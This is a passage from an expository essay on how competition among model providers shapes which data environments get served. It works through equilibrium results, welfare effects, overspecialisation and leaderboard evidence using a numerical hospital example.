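- the covariance matrix Σ_k of its inputs.

A model with coefficients m has this loss in environment k:

(m − θ_k)ᵀ Σ_k (m − θ_k)

This is the model's excess loss. At hospitals A and B, it is again the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the hospital's. Noise in the outcome adds the same amount to every provider's loss at a hospital, so it does not affect the hospital's choice. By contrast, the solutions of group DRO and V-REx change when one hospital is noisier than the other.

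A provider's payoff is its market share:

w₁ × (chance that environment 1 adopts its model) + w₂ × (chance that environment 2 does) + …

Xu and colleagues consider two rules for how environments choose. Under proximity choice, each environment adopts the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and providers that tie split the environment evenly. This rule suits a hospital that can test every model thoroughly on its own records.

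Under probability choice, the chance that an environment adopts a given model is proportional to exp(−loss/t), where t is a temperature. An environment choosing between two models picks the better one 73% of the time if their losses differ by t, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3t. As the temperature rises from very low to very high, the environment goes from almost always picking the best model to picking almost at random.

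A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of models, one for each provider, in which no provider could increase its share by changing only its own model. Xu and colleagues leave out mixed equilibria, in which providers choose models at random, because retraining is expensive and a firm typically deploys a single model.

A single provider has the whole market whatever it offers, so market share gives it no reason to prefer a good model to a bad one. Xu and colleagues assume that it offers the pooled model, which minimises the average loss weighted by demand. The pooled model also depends on the covariances. If X₂ had variance 4 at B instead of 1, an error in its coefficient would add four times as much to B's loss, and the pooled model's second coefficient would fall from 0.76 to 0.49.

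### Two providers under proximity choice

Under proximity choice, two providers can reach an equilibrium only if one environment has at least half of the demand. If it has more than half, the only equilibrium is for both providers to offer the best model for that environment. They then tie in every environment and get half the market each. A provider that switched models would lose the dominant environment and be left with less than half the market.

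If no environment has half the demand, one of the providers can always gain by changing its model. Any compromise between environments gives some weight to at least one of them, so a rival can do slightly worse in that environment and slightly better in all the others, which together have more than half the demand.

For example, suppose three hospitals have equal demand and best coefficients of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model (0.5, 0.5) has an excess loss of 0.5 at each hospital, which is the lowest possible worst-case loss. A rival that offers (0.5, 0.4) has an excess loss of 0.41 at the first two hospitals and 0.61 at the third, so it takes two thirds of the market. The first provider can then take two thirds by switching to (0.3, 0.4), which does better than the rival's model at the first and third hospitals. The rival can respond in the same way, and the process never ends.

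Other prediction contests do reach an equilibrium. In *Regression Equilibrium*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2019) studied players who compete on a single data distribution and score for each case that they predict accurately and their opponents don't. On any sample, this game has a pure equilibrium, and the players reach one if they keep making changes that improve their own scores. The difference is probably that a player in this game can't take a case from an accurate rival just by making a slightly closer prediction.

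We can apply Xu and colleagues' rules to hospitals A and B, which they don't analyse. Suppose each hospital's share of demand equals its share of patients, so that A has 70%. Both providers should then offer A's own model, (1, 1). The table shows what a provider would earn with various models if its rival already offered (1, 1).

| Model offered | Excess loss at A | Excess loss at B | Hospitals won | Market share |
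|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own, (1, 1) | 0 | 0.64 | ties at both | 0.5 |
| Pooled, (1, 0.76) | 0.058 | 0.314 | B | 0.3 |
| Group DRO, (1, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.16 | B | 0.3 |
| B's own, (1, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0 | B | 0.3 |
| Invariant, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | B | 0.3 |

The pooled model is almost as good as the rival's at A but still loses all of A's demand. The three methods differ greatly in how well they serve each hospital, but all get the same share, and copying the rival gets a larger share than any of them.

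If two providers both start with the pooled model, either could take 70% of the market by switching to (1, 0.77), which is slightly better for A. The other could respond with (1, 0.78), and neither has a reason to stop before (1, 1). B's excess loss is then 0.64, about twice its value under the pooled model.

### More than two providers

With three providers, the only equilibrium is still for all of them to fit A. Each gets a third of the market, while a provider that switched to B would get 30%. With four, each would get a quarter by fitting A, so one of them gains by fitting B.

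| Providers | Number fitting A | Number fitting B | Share of each provider at A | Share of each provider at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this example, the fourth provider has to fit B exactly because a rival could otherwise undercut it. It could win B's demand with the pooled model too, since its three rivals all offer (1, 1), but then one of those rivals, which has a share of only 0.23, could fit B exactly and take the 0.3.

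Xu and colleagues prove that, under proximity choice, two providers never offer the same model in equilibrium unless it is the best model for some environment. If two providers offered the same compromise, one could adjust its model to do slightly better in all but one of the environments they were splitting, and so win those environments outright. In some markets, though, a single provider can offer a compromise that nobody else does.

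In their example, three providers compete over three environments with weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Two providers fit the largest environment and each get a market share of 0.3. The third gets 0.4 by offering a compromise between the two smaller environments that beats the other providers' model in both. Many compromises do this, and all of them get 0.4, although their excess loss in the second environment ranges from about 1.5 to just under the 4 that the other providers' model has there. So even when competition leads a provider to serve two environments with one model, its market share doesn't depend on how good the compromise is.

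When there are many providers, the number that fit each environment is roughly proportional to its weight. Xu and colleagues also show that providers ignore small environments when each large environment has more than three times the combined weight of all the small ones and the number of providers is in a certain range. An equilibrium then exists, and in every equilibrium each provider fits one of the large environments exactly. Each small environment uses whichever of those models is best for it, and its weight counts towards that model's demand.

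In the paper's example, four environments have these weights and best coefficients:

| Environment | Weight | Best coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0.35 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 0.03 | (1, 0.1, 0) |
| 4 | 0.02 | (−1, 0, 0.1) |

Of the models for the two large environments, 1 and 2, the first works better in environment 3 and the second works better in environment 4. Environments 1 and 2 therefore have effective weights of 0.63 and 0.37. With ten providers, six fit environment 1 and four fit environment 2. Each of the six gets a share of 0.63/6 = 0.105, and each of the four gets 0.37/4 = 0.093. If one of the four moved to environment 1, it would get 0.63/7 = 0.09. If it moved to environment 3, it would get 0.03.

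In this example, the theorem applies when there are between 8 and 19 providers. Direct calculation shows that no provider gains by fitting environment 3 until there are 34 providers. Neglecting the small environments does little harm here, because they are so similar to the large ones that their excess loss is only 0.01. But the theorem doesn't require any similarity, so providers could also neglect a small environment with very different coefficients, leaving it with a large loss.

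Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, prove a more general result that covers proximity choice. Let p be the weight of the smallest environment. If the number of providers, N, exceeds 1/p, then in every pure equilibrium each provider fits some environment exactly, and every environment has at least one provider. This is because some provider always has a share of at most 1/N, which is less than p, and it could get at least p by fitting an environment that nobody else fits.

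They also prove that a pure equilibrium exists if there are at least 2/p providers, a weaker requirement than the one Xu and colleagues give for markets in which providers fit every environment. It lowers the sufficient number of providers from 149 to 100 in the four-environment example and from 10 to 7 for the two hospitals. Neither condition is necessary, since the hospitals have an equilibrium with any number of providers. But Frongillo and colleagues construct markets with slightly fewer than 2/p providers and no pure equilibrium, so no better general guarantee is possible.

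As the number of providers, N, grows, the share of providers at each environment approaches that environment's weight, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Frongillo and colleagues show that this also holds for the equilibria in which all providers choose at random with the same probabilities.

Forecasting contests are another case of their game. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is 70%, and the prize goes to the forecast closest to what happens, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. An honest forecaster would say 0.7. But with four or more contestants, they all say 0 or 1 in any pure equilibrium, and with ten, seven say 1. Like the honest forecast, the pooled hospital model has the lowest average loss, but a competitor's prediction is always closer to the outcome.

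### Customers who sometimes choose a worse model

Under probability choice, a small advantage brings only a little extra demand, so a provider no longer gains by giving up a lot at one hospital for a tiny lead at another.

Xu and colleagues' proofs use the condition that a small change to any provider's model can't raise its share. Suppose environment k adopts a particular provider's model with probability p_k. The condition means that this provider's model must be the one that pooled training would produce if each environment had a weight proportional to

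w_k × p_k × (1 − p_k)

The product p_k(1 − p_k) is largest when p_k is one half and close to zero when p_k is near 0 or 1. Providers therefore give the most weight to environments whose choice they can still influence and little weight to those they are almost sure to win or lose.

With two providers, the rival's probability is 1 − p_k, so the product is the same for both and they must offer the same model. All the probabilities are then one half, and the weights reduce to w_k. So the only possible equilibrium is for both to offer the pooled model.

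It is an equilibrium only if the temperature is high enough. Xu and colleagues prove that a temperature of twice the largest excess loss among models that minimise some weighted average of the environments' losses is always sufficient. For hospitals A and B, this excess loss is 0.64, so the guarantee starts at 1.28. A direct calculation gives a much lower threshold of about 0.064. Below that, a provider could gain by switching to a model close to A's own.

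Below the threshold, two providers have no pure equilibrium under probability choice, even though the hospitals almost always choose the better model and proximity choice has an equilibrium. This is because (1, 1) is never stable under probability choice when both providers offer it. If one provider switches to (1, 0.99), its loss rises by 0.0001 at A and falls by 0.016 at B. The switch hardly changes its chance of winning A but noticeably raises its chance of winning B. Under proximity choice, it would lose all of A by making the same switch.

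With more than two providers, the pooled model is again an equilibrium above a threshold temperature. For the hospitals, this threshold rises from 0.064 with two providers towards about 0.30 as their number grows. At a high enough temperature, the pooled model is the only equilibrium. Xu and colleagues prove that, at low temperatures and with enough providers, there is an equilibrium close to the one under proximity choice, in which each provider's coefficients are within a distance t² of a specialised model's. The proof also requires that the share from dividing one environment among a whole number of providers never equals the share from dividing another.

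At intermediate temperatures, both kinds of equilibrium can exist in the same market. In the paper's example, eight providers serve two environments with weights of 0.53 and 0.47. The second coefficient is 1 everywhere, and the best first coefficient is 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. At a temperature of 0.4, it is an equilibrium for all eight providers to offer the pooled model, whose first coefficient is 0.53. It is also an equilibrium for four providers to offer a model with a first coefficient of about 0.76 and the other four to offer one with a first coefficient of about 0.30.

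We can check the second equilibrium using the weights above. A provider that offers 0.76 wins about 19% of environment 1 and 6% of environment 2, so p(1 − p) is 0.15 for the first and 0.05 for the second. After multiplying by demand, environment 1 has 76% of the total weight, which gives a coefficient of 0.76 again. Specialising in an environment increases its weight for that provider, which is a reason to keep specialising. If everyone offers the pooled model, though, each provider wins the same fraction of both environments, and none gains by being the first to specialise. Which equilibrium the market reaches may therefore depend on how it started.

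Economists found a similar pattern much earlier in models of where shops locate, which go back to Harold Hotelling's 1929 paper "Stability in Competition". De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*, showed that any number of firms will gather at the centre of the market if customers' tastes vary enough. Varied tastes have a similar effect to a high temperature, because they lead some customers to choose a shop that isn't the nearest.

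### Simulations

Xu and colleagues estimated the thresholds in ten randomly generated games, because their theorems don't give exact values. Each game had two environments and two inputs, with between 2 and 30 providers, and the smaller environment had at least 10% of the demand. For each temperature, they tested whether a provider could gain by switching to any of 501 compromises between the two environments.

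The lowest temperature at which the pooled model was an equilibrium generally rose with the number of providers and then levelled off. It was often 10% to 20% of the temperature at which the theorem guarantees this equilibrium. So all the providers can settle on the pooled model even when customers aren't very careless in their choices.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the highest temperature at which specialised models were an equilibrium. That temperature rose and fell as they added providers, because a whole number of providers can't always divide in proportion to demand. Specialised equilibria often existed with fewer providers than the theorem requires. In some games, both kinds of equilibrium existed over a range of temperatures, but this became less likely as the number of providers grew.

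The search for specialised equilibria started from the proximity solution and could have missed some, so these temperatures are lower bounds. The simulations show how much the theorems leave undetermined, but they assume the same rules as the theorems, so they aren't evidence about how real providers behave.

### Does market share reward robustness?

Providers have little reason to offer IRM's model, (1, 0), when hospitals A and B are the only customers. Xu and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium under probability choice, every provider's model minimises some weighted average of the environments' losses. For A and B, these are the models (1, c) with c between 0.2 and 1. The pooled and group DRO models are in this set, but (1, 0) is not. A provider offering (1, 0) could gain demand at both hospitals, whatever its rivals did, by switching to (1, 0.2), which has a lower loss at both.

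The invariant model's advantage is at hospital C, where the best coefficients are (1, −1). If C isn't a customer, protecting it earns nothing. Suppose instead that C joins the market with a share c of demand, and A and B divide the rest 70 to 30 as before. Under proximity choice, if a rival offers (1, 1), copying it still earns 0.5. A provider that offers the pooled model wins B and C, so it earns

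0.3(1 − c) + c = 0.3 + 0.7c

This equals 0.5 when c is 2/7, or about 29%, and is larger for any higher c. A's share has then fallen to half, so fitting A is no longer the obvious choice.

However, C's arrival gives the provider no reason to choose the invariant model over the pooled one. The rival's excess loss at C is 4, so the provider would win C with either the pooled model, whose excess loss there is 3.10, or the invariant model, whose excess loss is 1. Even the model (1, 0.99), with a loss of 3.96 at C, would win both B and C and earn the same share. Under proximity choice, a provider's model only has to rank first, which it can do even if it is nearly useless.

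Further competition does help C, though for a different reason. If C has between 2/7 and half of the demand, it is an equilibrium for both providers to offer B's model, (1, 0.2). B's coefficients are between those of A and C, so no other model does better at both A and C, as a provider would need to do to win more than half the market. C's excess loss is then 1.44. Xu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists without a dominant environment, but their theorem assumes that the three hospitals' coefficients form a triangle, and here they lie on a line.

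Under probability choice, the size of the advantage also matters. At a temperature of 1, against a rival that offers (1, 1), the pooled model wins C 71% of the time and the invariant model 95% of the time. The invariant model does worse at A, but it earns a larger total share than the pooled model once C has more than about 35% of demand. When both providers settle on the pooled model at a high temperature, that model depends on C's share of demand. If C had about 43% of demand, the pooled coefficient on X₂ would be zero, and both providers would offer (1, 0).

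In each of these cases, a provider protects C only because C already has a large share of demand. Robust methods are meant for environments that nobody has sampled yet, and those have no weight in the game. A provider might still care about them because it expects to sell there later or worries about its reputation, but the game counts only market share.

### What the game leaves out

Xu and colleagues' results are for linear models. These include a new last layer on top of a pretrained network's frozen features, provided that everyone uses the same features. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study a related market without this restriction. In their game, platforms choose from a fixed set of generative models, and each type of user chooses a platform. They also find that a pure equilibrium may not exist, both when users always choose the platform whose model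 suits them best and when they sometimes choose a worse one.

In one of their examples, half the users rate two models 0.90 and 0.85, and the other half rate them 0.35 and 0.80. The first model has a much lower average, but one of two platforms still offers it in equilibrium because half the users prefer it. Wei and colleagues also give a condition under which a dominant type of user leads every platform to choose the same model. The condition doesn't depend on the number of platforms, but it should. With enough platforms, one would gain by switching to a model that a minority prefers, as the fourth provider does at the hospitals.

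The paper also simulates three platforms choosing among up to five image generators. Adding a generator that was good at different subjects made the market more diverse, but adding a strong one that resembled the existing leader made it less diverse. In some simulated markets, the platforms kept cycling through choices without settling.

Xu and colleagues' game has no prices, and adding them could reverse some of the results. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, analysed two sellers who choose locations on a line and then set prices. If buyers' travel costs rise with the square of distance, each seller gains by moving as far as possible from the other. If both choose the same location, competition drives their prices down to production cost, which is zero in the model.

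Two providers that both offered A's model would face the same problem, since no hospital would pay more for one than for the other. A provider that fitted its model to B instead could charge B for reducing its excess loss from 0.64 to zero. Specialising might then be more profitable, even with a smaller market share. But this isn't certain, because de Palma and colleagues found that firms at the centre can charge more than their costs when tastes vary enough.

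Development costs also affect which models providers choose. In the game, the fourth provider gains by fitting B because a provider can fit any hospital for free. If B's data were expensive to obtain, more providers might serve A before any served B.

The game also assumes that providers know every environment's coefficients, covariances and weight exactly. Real providers have to estimate them, and the estimates would be worst for small environments with few records. A provider that tried to fit B exactly would have some error, and a rival with better data could take B from it. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that players in their game can come close to an equilibrium using a fairly small sample, but their game has only one data distribution.

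Finally, each provider in the game offers the same model to everyone. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) drops a similar restriction for language models. Each provider has its own pretrained model but can choose a different amount of computation for each type of task, such as less for looking up facts and more for mathematics. A choice for one task doesn't limit the choices for others, so the providers compete separately on each. If the providers in the hospital example could tailor a model to each hospital at no cost, they would all offer (1, 1) to A and (1, 0.2) to B, and neither hospital would have any excess loss. But they would need to know B's coefficients, and they couldn't tailor a model to a hospital without data.

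## Does competition serve every environment well?

A provider can win market share with a model that serves some hospitals badly, so an equilibrium between providers isn't necessarily good for the hospitals. We can judge an equilibrium by how well each hospital does with the best model available to it, by how well each model does across all the hospitals, or by how much variety the market offers. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. The table shows what happens at hospitals A and B when each always adopts the model with the lowest loss.

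| Providers | Models on offer | Average excess loss if each hospital uses its best option | Average excess loss of each model over all patients | Excess loss at C with its best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.76) | 0.134 | 0.134 | 3.10 |
| 2 or 3 | (1, 1) | 0.192 | 0.192 | 4.00 |
| 4 or more | (1, 1) and (1, 0.2) | 0 | 0.192 and 0.448 | 1.44 |

A second provider makes predictions worse on average, because nobody then offers the pooled model. A fourth provider fits B and removes all the excess loss. But both models then available are worse over all patients than the pooled model was, so a hospital that picks the wrong one is worse off than with a single provider. C also gains from the fourth provider, but only because B's coefficients happen to be closer to its own.

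### Accuracy markets

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, give the most hopeful account of competition. In their market, firms classify users, and each user picks at random among the firms that classify them correctly, or picks none if every firm is wrong. Welfare is the share of users whom at least one firm classifies correctly.

With two firms, each firm's market share is

½ × (its accuracy + the share of users for whom only it is right)

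because it gets all the users for whom only it is right and half of those for whom both are.

Suppose both firms use a model that is right for 80% of users, so each has a share of 40%. Another model is right for only 75% of users, but that 75% includes 15 of the 20 percentage points that the first model gets wrong. A firm that switches to it gets ½(75 + 15) = 45%. Its rival is now the only correct firm for 20% of users, so it gets ½(80 + 20) = 50%. Welfare rises from 80% to 95%, and both firms gain, although the firm that switched is now less accurate.

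If two firms start with the same model, competition can't reduce welfare, which is the sum of their shares. At equilibrium, neither firm's share can be lower than it was at the start, because either firm could go back to the starting model and get at least its original share, which was half of that model's accuracy. A firm could also copy its rival and get at least half of the rival's share, so neither firm can have more than two thirds of the users who choose a firm.

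A firm responds to its rivals by weighting each training case by 1/(1 + the number of rivals that predict it correctly), then training as usual. Einav and Rosenfeld tried this with linear classifiers on three datasets. Two come from COMPAS and involve predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, one for any crime and the other for a violent crime. The third, Adult, involves predicting people's income. All the firms started with the same model, trained for accuracy, and the markets settled within two rounds of retraining. The table shows how much welfare rose.

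| Firms | COMPAS, any crime | COMPAS, violent crime | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 52% | 17% |
| 3 | 44% | 62% | 22% |
| 6 | 50% | 64% | 23% |

Most of the gain came with the first two or three firms. For arrests for any crime, welfare reached 0.85 with two firms, 0.95 with three and the maximum of 1 with five.

Individual models could still be poor. In one market with three firms using boosted trees, the firm that moved first won the largest share of users, 36%, with a model that was right less than half the time. For 28.5% of users, it was the only firm whose model was correct.

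Welfare is a generous measure. On a yes-or-no question, one firm that always answers yes and another that always answers no together give a welfare of 1, because one of them is right for every user. This helps users only if they can tell which firm is right. Someone who tries two music services can tell which recommends better songs, but a patient with two conflicting prognoses can't wait to see which comes true. Einav and Rosenfeld suggest that users could learn from experience or from a firm's reputation, which should work if the same firm keeps being right for the same kind of user. They also say that their results depend on firms making their models transparent and users choosing carefully, and that real markets are likely to fall short of these conditions.

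### How better data can reduce welfare

Einav and Rosenfeld also found that giving firms more information could lower welfare. With two firms, welfare after competition reached 1 when they used two input features, but 0.84 when they used all of them. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) had already explained how this can happen in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*.

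In their example, the right answer is 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the other 40%, and the data don't show which users are which. A single provider would answer 1 for everyone and be wrong for 40%. With three providers, two answer 1 and the third answers 0, because that gets it 40% of the users instead of a third. Every user can then choose a provider that answers correctly, so none ends up with a wrong answer.

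Now suppose better data divide the users into two equal groups. The right answer is 0 for 60% of the first group and 1 for 80% of the second. The error of the best single model falls from 40% to 30%. In the first group, the providers still offer both answers. In the second, a provider that answered 0 would win only 20% of the group, less than the third it gets by agreeing with the others. All three therefore answer 1, and the other 20% of that group get a wrong answer. The share of all users with a wrong answer rises from zero to 10%, even though the best single model has become more accurate.

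If m providers can choose any answer for each input, one of them offers the less common answer only if it is right for more than 1/m of the users with that input. With six providers, someone would answer 0 in the second group too, and nobody would get a wrong answer. With two, the threshold is one half, so both always give the more common answer and competition brings no benefit. In Einav and Rosenfeld's market, users leave if every provider is wrong, which gives providers more reason to disagree and would lower the threshold for two providers to one third.

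A less well-known provider also has more reason to differ from its rival. Suppose that when two providers are equally good for a user, users choose the better-known one 80% of the time. The other provider gets 20% of users if it gives the same answer as its rival, so it gains by switching to the less common answer only if that answer is right for more than 20%. If the less common answer is right for 19% of users, both providers ignore it and those 19% get a wrong answer. If it is right for 30%, the providers vary their answers at random, and only 14% of users get a wrong one.

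Jagadeesan and colleagues found a similar pattern with real images. Between three and eight providers trained linear classifiers on features from the same pretrained network and competed over 50,000 images in ten classes. The best single classifier did worse with features from ResNet18 than with those from VGG16, but under competition fewer users got wrong answers with ResNet18, regardless of the number of providers.

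Better data can remove some of the benefit of competition by giving providers less reason to disagree, but these results don't mean that better data are usually harmful. In the theory with equally well-known providers, the share of users who get a wrong answer never exceeds the error of the best single model, and perfect data would bring both to zero. The simulations assume that every provider uses the same features, so they don't cover the case where one provider improves its data and its rivals don't.

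### When a better model reduces variety

Many companies offer models they didn't develop. Canva, for example, includes the image generator Stable Diffusion in its design tools. Wei and colleagues show how a new model can make users worse off on average in a market of such companies. They add a third model to their example with two equal groups of users. The table shows how highly each group rates each model.

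| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Second group | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Welfare is the average rating the two groups give their best available model. Before model 3 arrives, the two platforms offer different models, so welfare is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. Once model 3 is available, both platforms adopt it and welfare falls to (0.91 + 0.77)/2 = 0.84, because the second group loses 0.03 while the first gains only 0.01.

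Welfare would be 0.855 if one platform offered model 2 and the other model 3. But in this market a platform earns its share of users multiplied by their rating. If its rival offers model 3, a platform that offers model 2 wins the second group and earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If it also offers model 3, it wins half of each group and earns 0.42. The two choices would earn the same if platforms earned only market share, so the fall in welfare depends on how platforms earn money.

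A third platform would solve the problem in this example. With three platforms sharing model 3, each would earn 0.28, so one would gain by switching to model 2, and welfare would rise to 0.855. But Wei and colleagues construct another market in which adding a platform lowers welfare. They prove that this can happen only if the existing platforms change their models in response, since otherwise users still have all their earlier options. In their simulations with image generators, adding platforms improved welfare but never raised it to the highest possible level.

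Market shares can be misleading about variety. Wei and colleagues use a standard measure of concentration, the sum of squared market shares, and also count the different models on offer. If three platforms offer the same model and split the users evenly, the first measure shows the greatest possible diversity, although users have no real choice.

In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) simulated learners competing on data such as weather, traffic and commodity prices, with only the winner of each round learning from the result. The learners came to specialise in different conditions, even without a bonus for doing so. This supports the idea that competition can create variety, but the rule that only winners learn is extreme, and it isn't clear that real firms learn this way.

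### Learning only from one's own users

The theories of competition described so far assume that providers have data on everyone. In practice, a provider often learns mainly from its own users. If it serves a group badly, few members of that group choose it, so it gets little data to help it improve. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) calls this the overspecialisation trap.

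In their setup, each user has a favourite provider, perhaps out of habit or brand loyalty. The user chooses this provider with probability τ, and otherwise chooses the one whose model has the lowest loss for that user. After each choice, only the chosen provider updates its model.

Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is at least one half, training can lead a provider to a model far worse than the best one available. For any ε and any larger number Γ, there is a market in which some model has a loss of at most ε over the whole population, but one provider's training leads to a model with a loss of at least Γ.

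Their proof uses two groups and a single input x with variance 1. The outcome is Cx in the first group and −x in the second, and each group has its own favourite provider. If C = 9 and the first group is 1% of the population, the best single model predicts −0.9x and has an average loss of 0.99. The first group's provider ends up predicting 9x, which is perfect for that group but has an average loss of 99 over the whole population. Making C larger and the first group smaller can increase the provider's loss without limit while keeping the best single model's loss below ε.

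The condition on τ means that each provider always sees at least half of the group that favours it. This prevents training from ending with the providers serving each other's groups. When τ is lower, the outcome can depend on the starting models.

Every user in this example gets a perfect prediction, because their favourite provider is also the best one. But the models are specialised, so if the second provider closed, 99% of users would have to switch to a model whose loss for them is 100.

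As a remedy, Narang and colleagues propose that a provider learn from its rivals' predictions, which they call probing. The provider collects inputs from the whole population, without outcomes, and runs them through rival models to get predictions. It then trains on its own users' data and the median of these predictions, giving the data from rivals a weight p. Language-model developers already do something similar when they train one model on another's answers.

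Probing works only if the borrowed predictions are accurate. The median is reliable if more than half of the models are good for the whole population. A provider that knows of one such model can ask that one alone. Even if every rival is specialised, the provider can succeed if it knows each user's favourite provider and asks that one. With enough queries, the new model's loss over the whole population is at most a constant times

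(1 + 1/p) × ε + B

where ε is the loss of the best single model and B is the average squared error of the borrowed predictions.

Improving a model for the whole population can make it worse for the provider's existing users. If the first provider in the example probed with p = 1, its average loss over the population would fall from 99 to 1, but its loss for its own group would rise from 0 to 96. The provider must know each user's favourite provider to probe, so it could instead use that information as an input and serve both groups well.

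Narang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They assigned each user a favourite provider by grouping similar users or, for Amazon reviews, by product category. Without probing, some models were far less accurate over all users than a model trained on everyone's data, even when users chose by quality 70% of the time.

In a second set of tests, one provider used probing, and users chose by quality 30% of the time. The provider's accuracy at predicting employment from US census data rose from about 60% to 78%, one percentage point below a model trained on everyone's data. About 50 predictions from rivals were enough for most of this gain. On film ratings, the provider's squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. Probing also helped it classify the Amazon reviews as positive or negative. On all three datasets, probing still helped when the provider sometimes asked the wrong rival.

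The results are encouraging, but the researchers created the users' loyalties themselves. Rivals must also allow the queries, and the provider needs inputs that represent the whole population. Narang and colleagues warn that training could become unstable if providers kept learning from each other's changing models.

### Evidence from language models

Language models provide a real market to compare with these theories. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied 422 models from 59 organisations, using ratings from LM Arena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The data run from March 2024 to September 2026, and the analysis uses eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

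Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, compared with 61% for the 20th-ranked model and 66% for the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. On the usual rating scale, a model 100 points behind wins about 36% of comparisons.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For every extra ten points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, it improved by 4.8 points more, on average, at its next release. Chance could explain part of this, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that measurement noise alone didn't explain the pattern.

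The models still differed in their strengths, however. Raman and colleagues measured how well each developer's best model did in each category, after adjusting for the model's overall strength and the category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter. For example, Cohere was consistently stronger in creative writing than its overall rating would suggest, and Anthropic was consistently weaker in the English category. If strengths and weaknesses changed at random each quarter, almost none would last that long, although a developer's successive models probably resemble each other for reasons unrelated to competition. Overall, these differences first grew and then shrank.

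Usage also became more evenly spread among developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The effective number of developers, which is one divided by the sum of their squared usage shares, rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. This figure does not measure whether the models became more different.

The pattern fits Raman and colleagues' theory of competition, in which developers catch up in performance but keep different strengths because some find certain capabilities cheaper to improve. But the data don't show that competition caused the pattern. There is no similar market without competition for comparison, and developers could also have caught up because research methods spread or because further progress became harder for the leaders. Raman and colleagues say that cause is especially hard to establish here because competition and model development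 change together. Part of the narrowing may also come from more models entering the ranking, which tends to bring the 10th or 50th best closer to the top even if the typical model is no closer.

The ratings are also weak evidence of how well models serve neglected environments. Categories such as coding and mathematics are types of task rather than groups of users, and a rating averages the preferences of whoever votes. A model could rise in every category while getting worse for a small group of users.

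### Possible remedies

Adding providers is the remedy with the most theoretical support. In the models of Jagadeesan and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, it leads providers to serve smaller groups, and in Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments it raised welfare. But the first few additional providers may not help, as hospital B shows, and small environments may need many more. If the smallest environment has 1% of demand, the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues guarantees it a model of its own only when there are more than 100 providers.

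Hospitals could also compare models more carefully, by testing them on their own records instead of relying on an overall ranking. This helps each hospital choose a model, but it also changes which models providers offer. With two providers, B's excess loss is 0.314 if hospitals choose loosely enough for both providers to offer the pooled model, but 0.64 if hospitals always pick the model with the lowest loss. With four providers, careful comparison reduces B's excess loss to zero. Better comparison is therefore most useful when there are enough providers for at least one to serve the smaller groups.

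A government or charity could instead reward providers for serving a neglected environment. None of these papers tests such a reward, but we can calculate its effect in the hospital game. Suppose each unit of B's demand is worth r times as much to a provider as a unit of A's. With three providers, one gains by fitting B once r exceeds about 1.17, so a bonus of less than 20% is enough. With two providers, nothing changes until r exceeds 2.33, when both fit B and A has an excess loss of 0.64 instead. The size of a useful reward therefore depends on the number of competitors, and a reward that is too large can change which hospital is neglected.

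Rewarding quality as well as market share may not be enough, because the platforms in Wei and colleagues' example already earn more when users rate their models more highly. Leaderboards could give more weight to neglected tasks. In Raman and colleagues' model, this would encourage developers to improve on those tasks, but they don't test this prediction with their data.

Einav and Rosenfeld recommend that governments encourage or require firms to make their models public, so that each firm can find the users its rivals serve badly. Open models would also make probing easier and give neglected users a fallback. If anyone could use the pooled model for free, two competing providers would still fit A, but B's excess loss would fall from 0.64 to 0.314. The average over both hospitals would be 0.094, lower than any single linear model can achieve.

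Someone would have to pay for that open model without expecting to win customers. It could also be risky for every provider to build on the same open model, since Jagadeesan and colleagues' results suggest that better shared features can lead providers to make the same mistakes. A hospital with its own records could adapt an open model to its patients. C has no such records, so a free copy of the pooled model would still leave it with an excess loss of 3.10.
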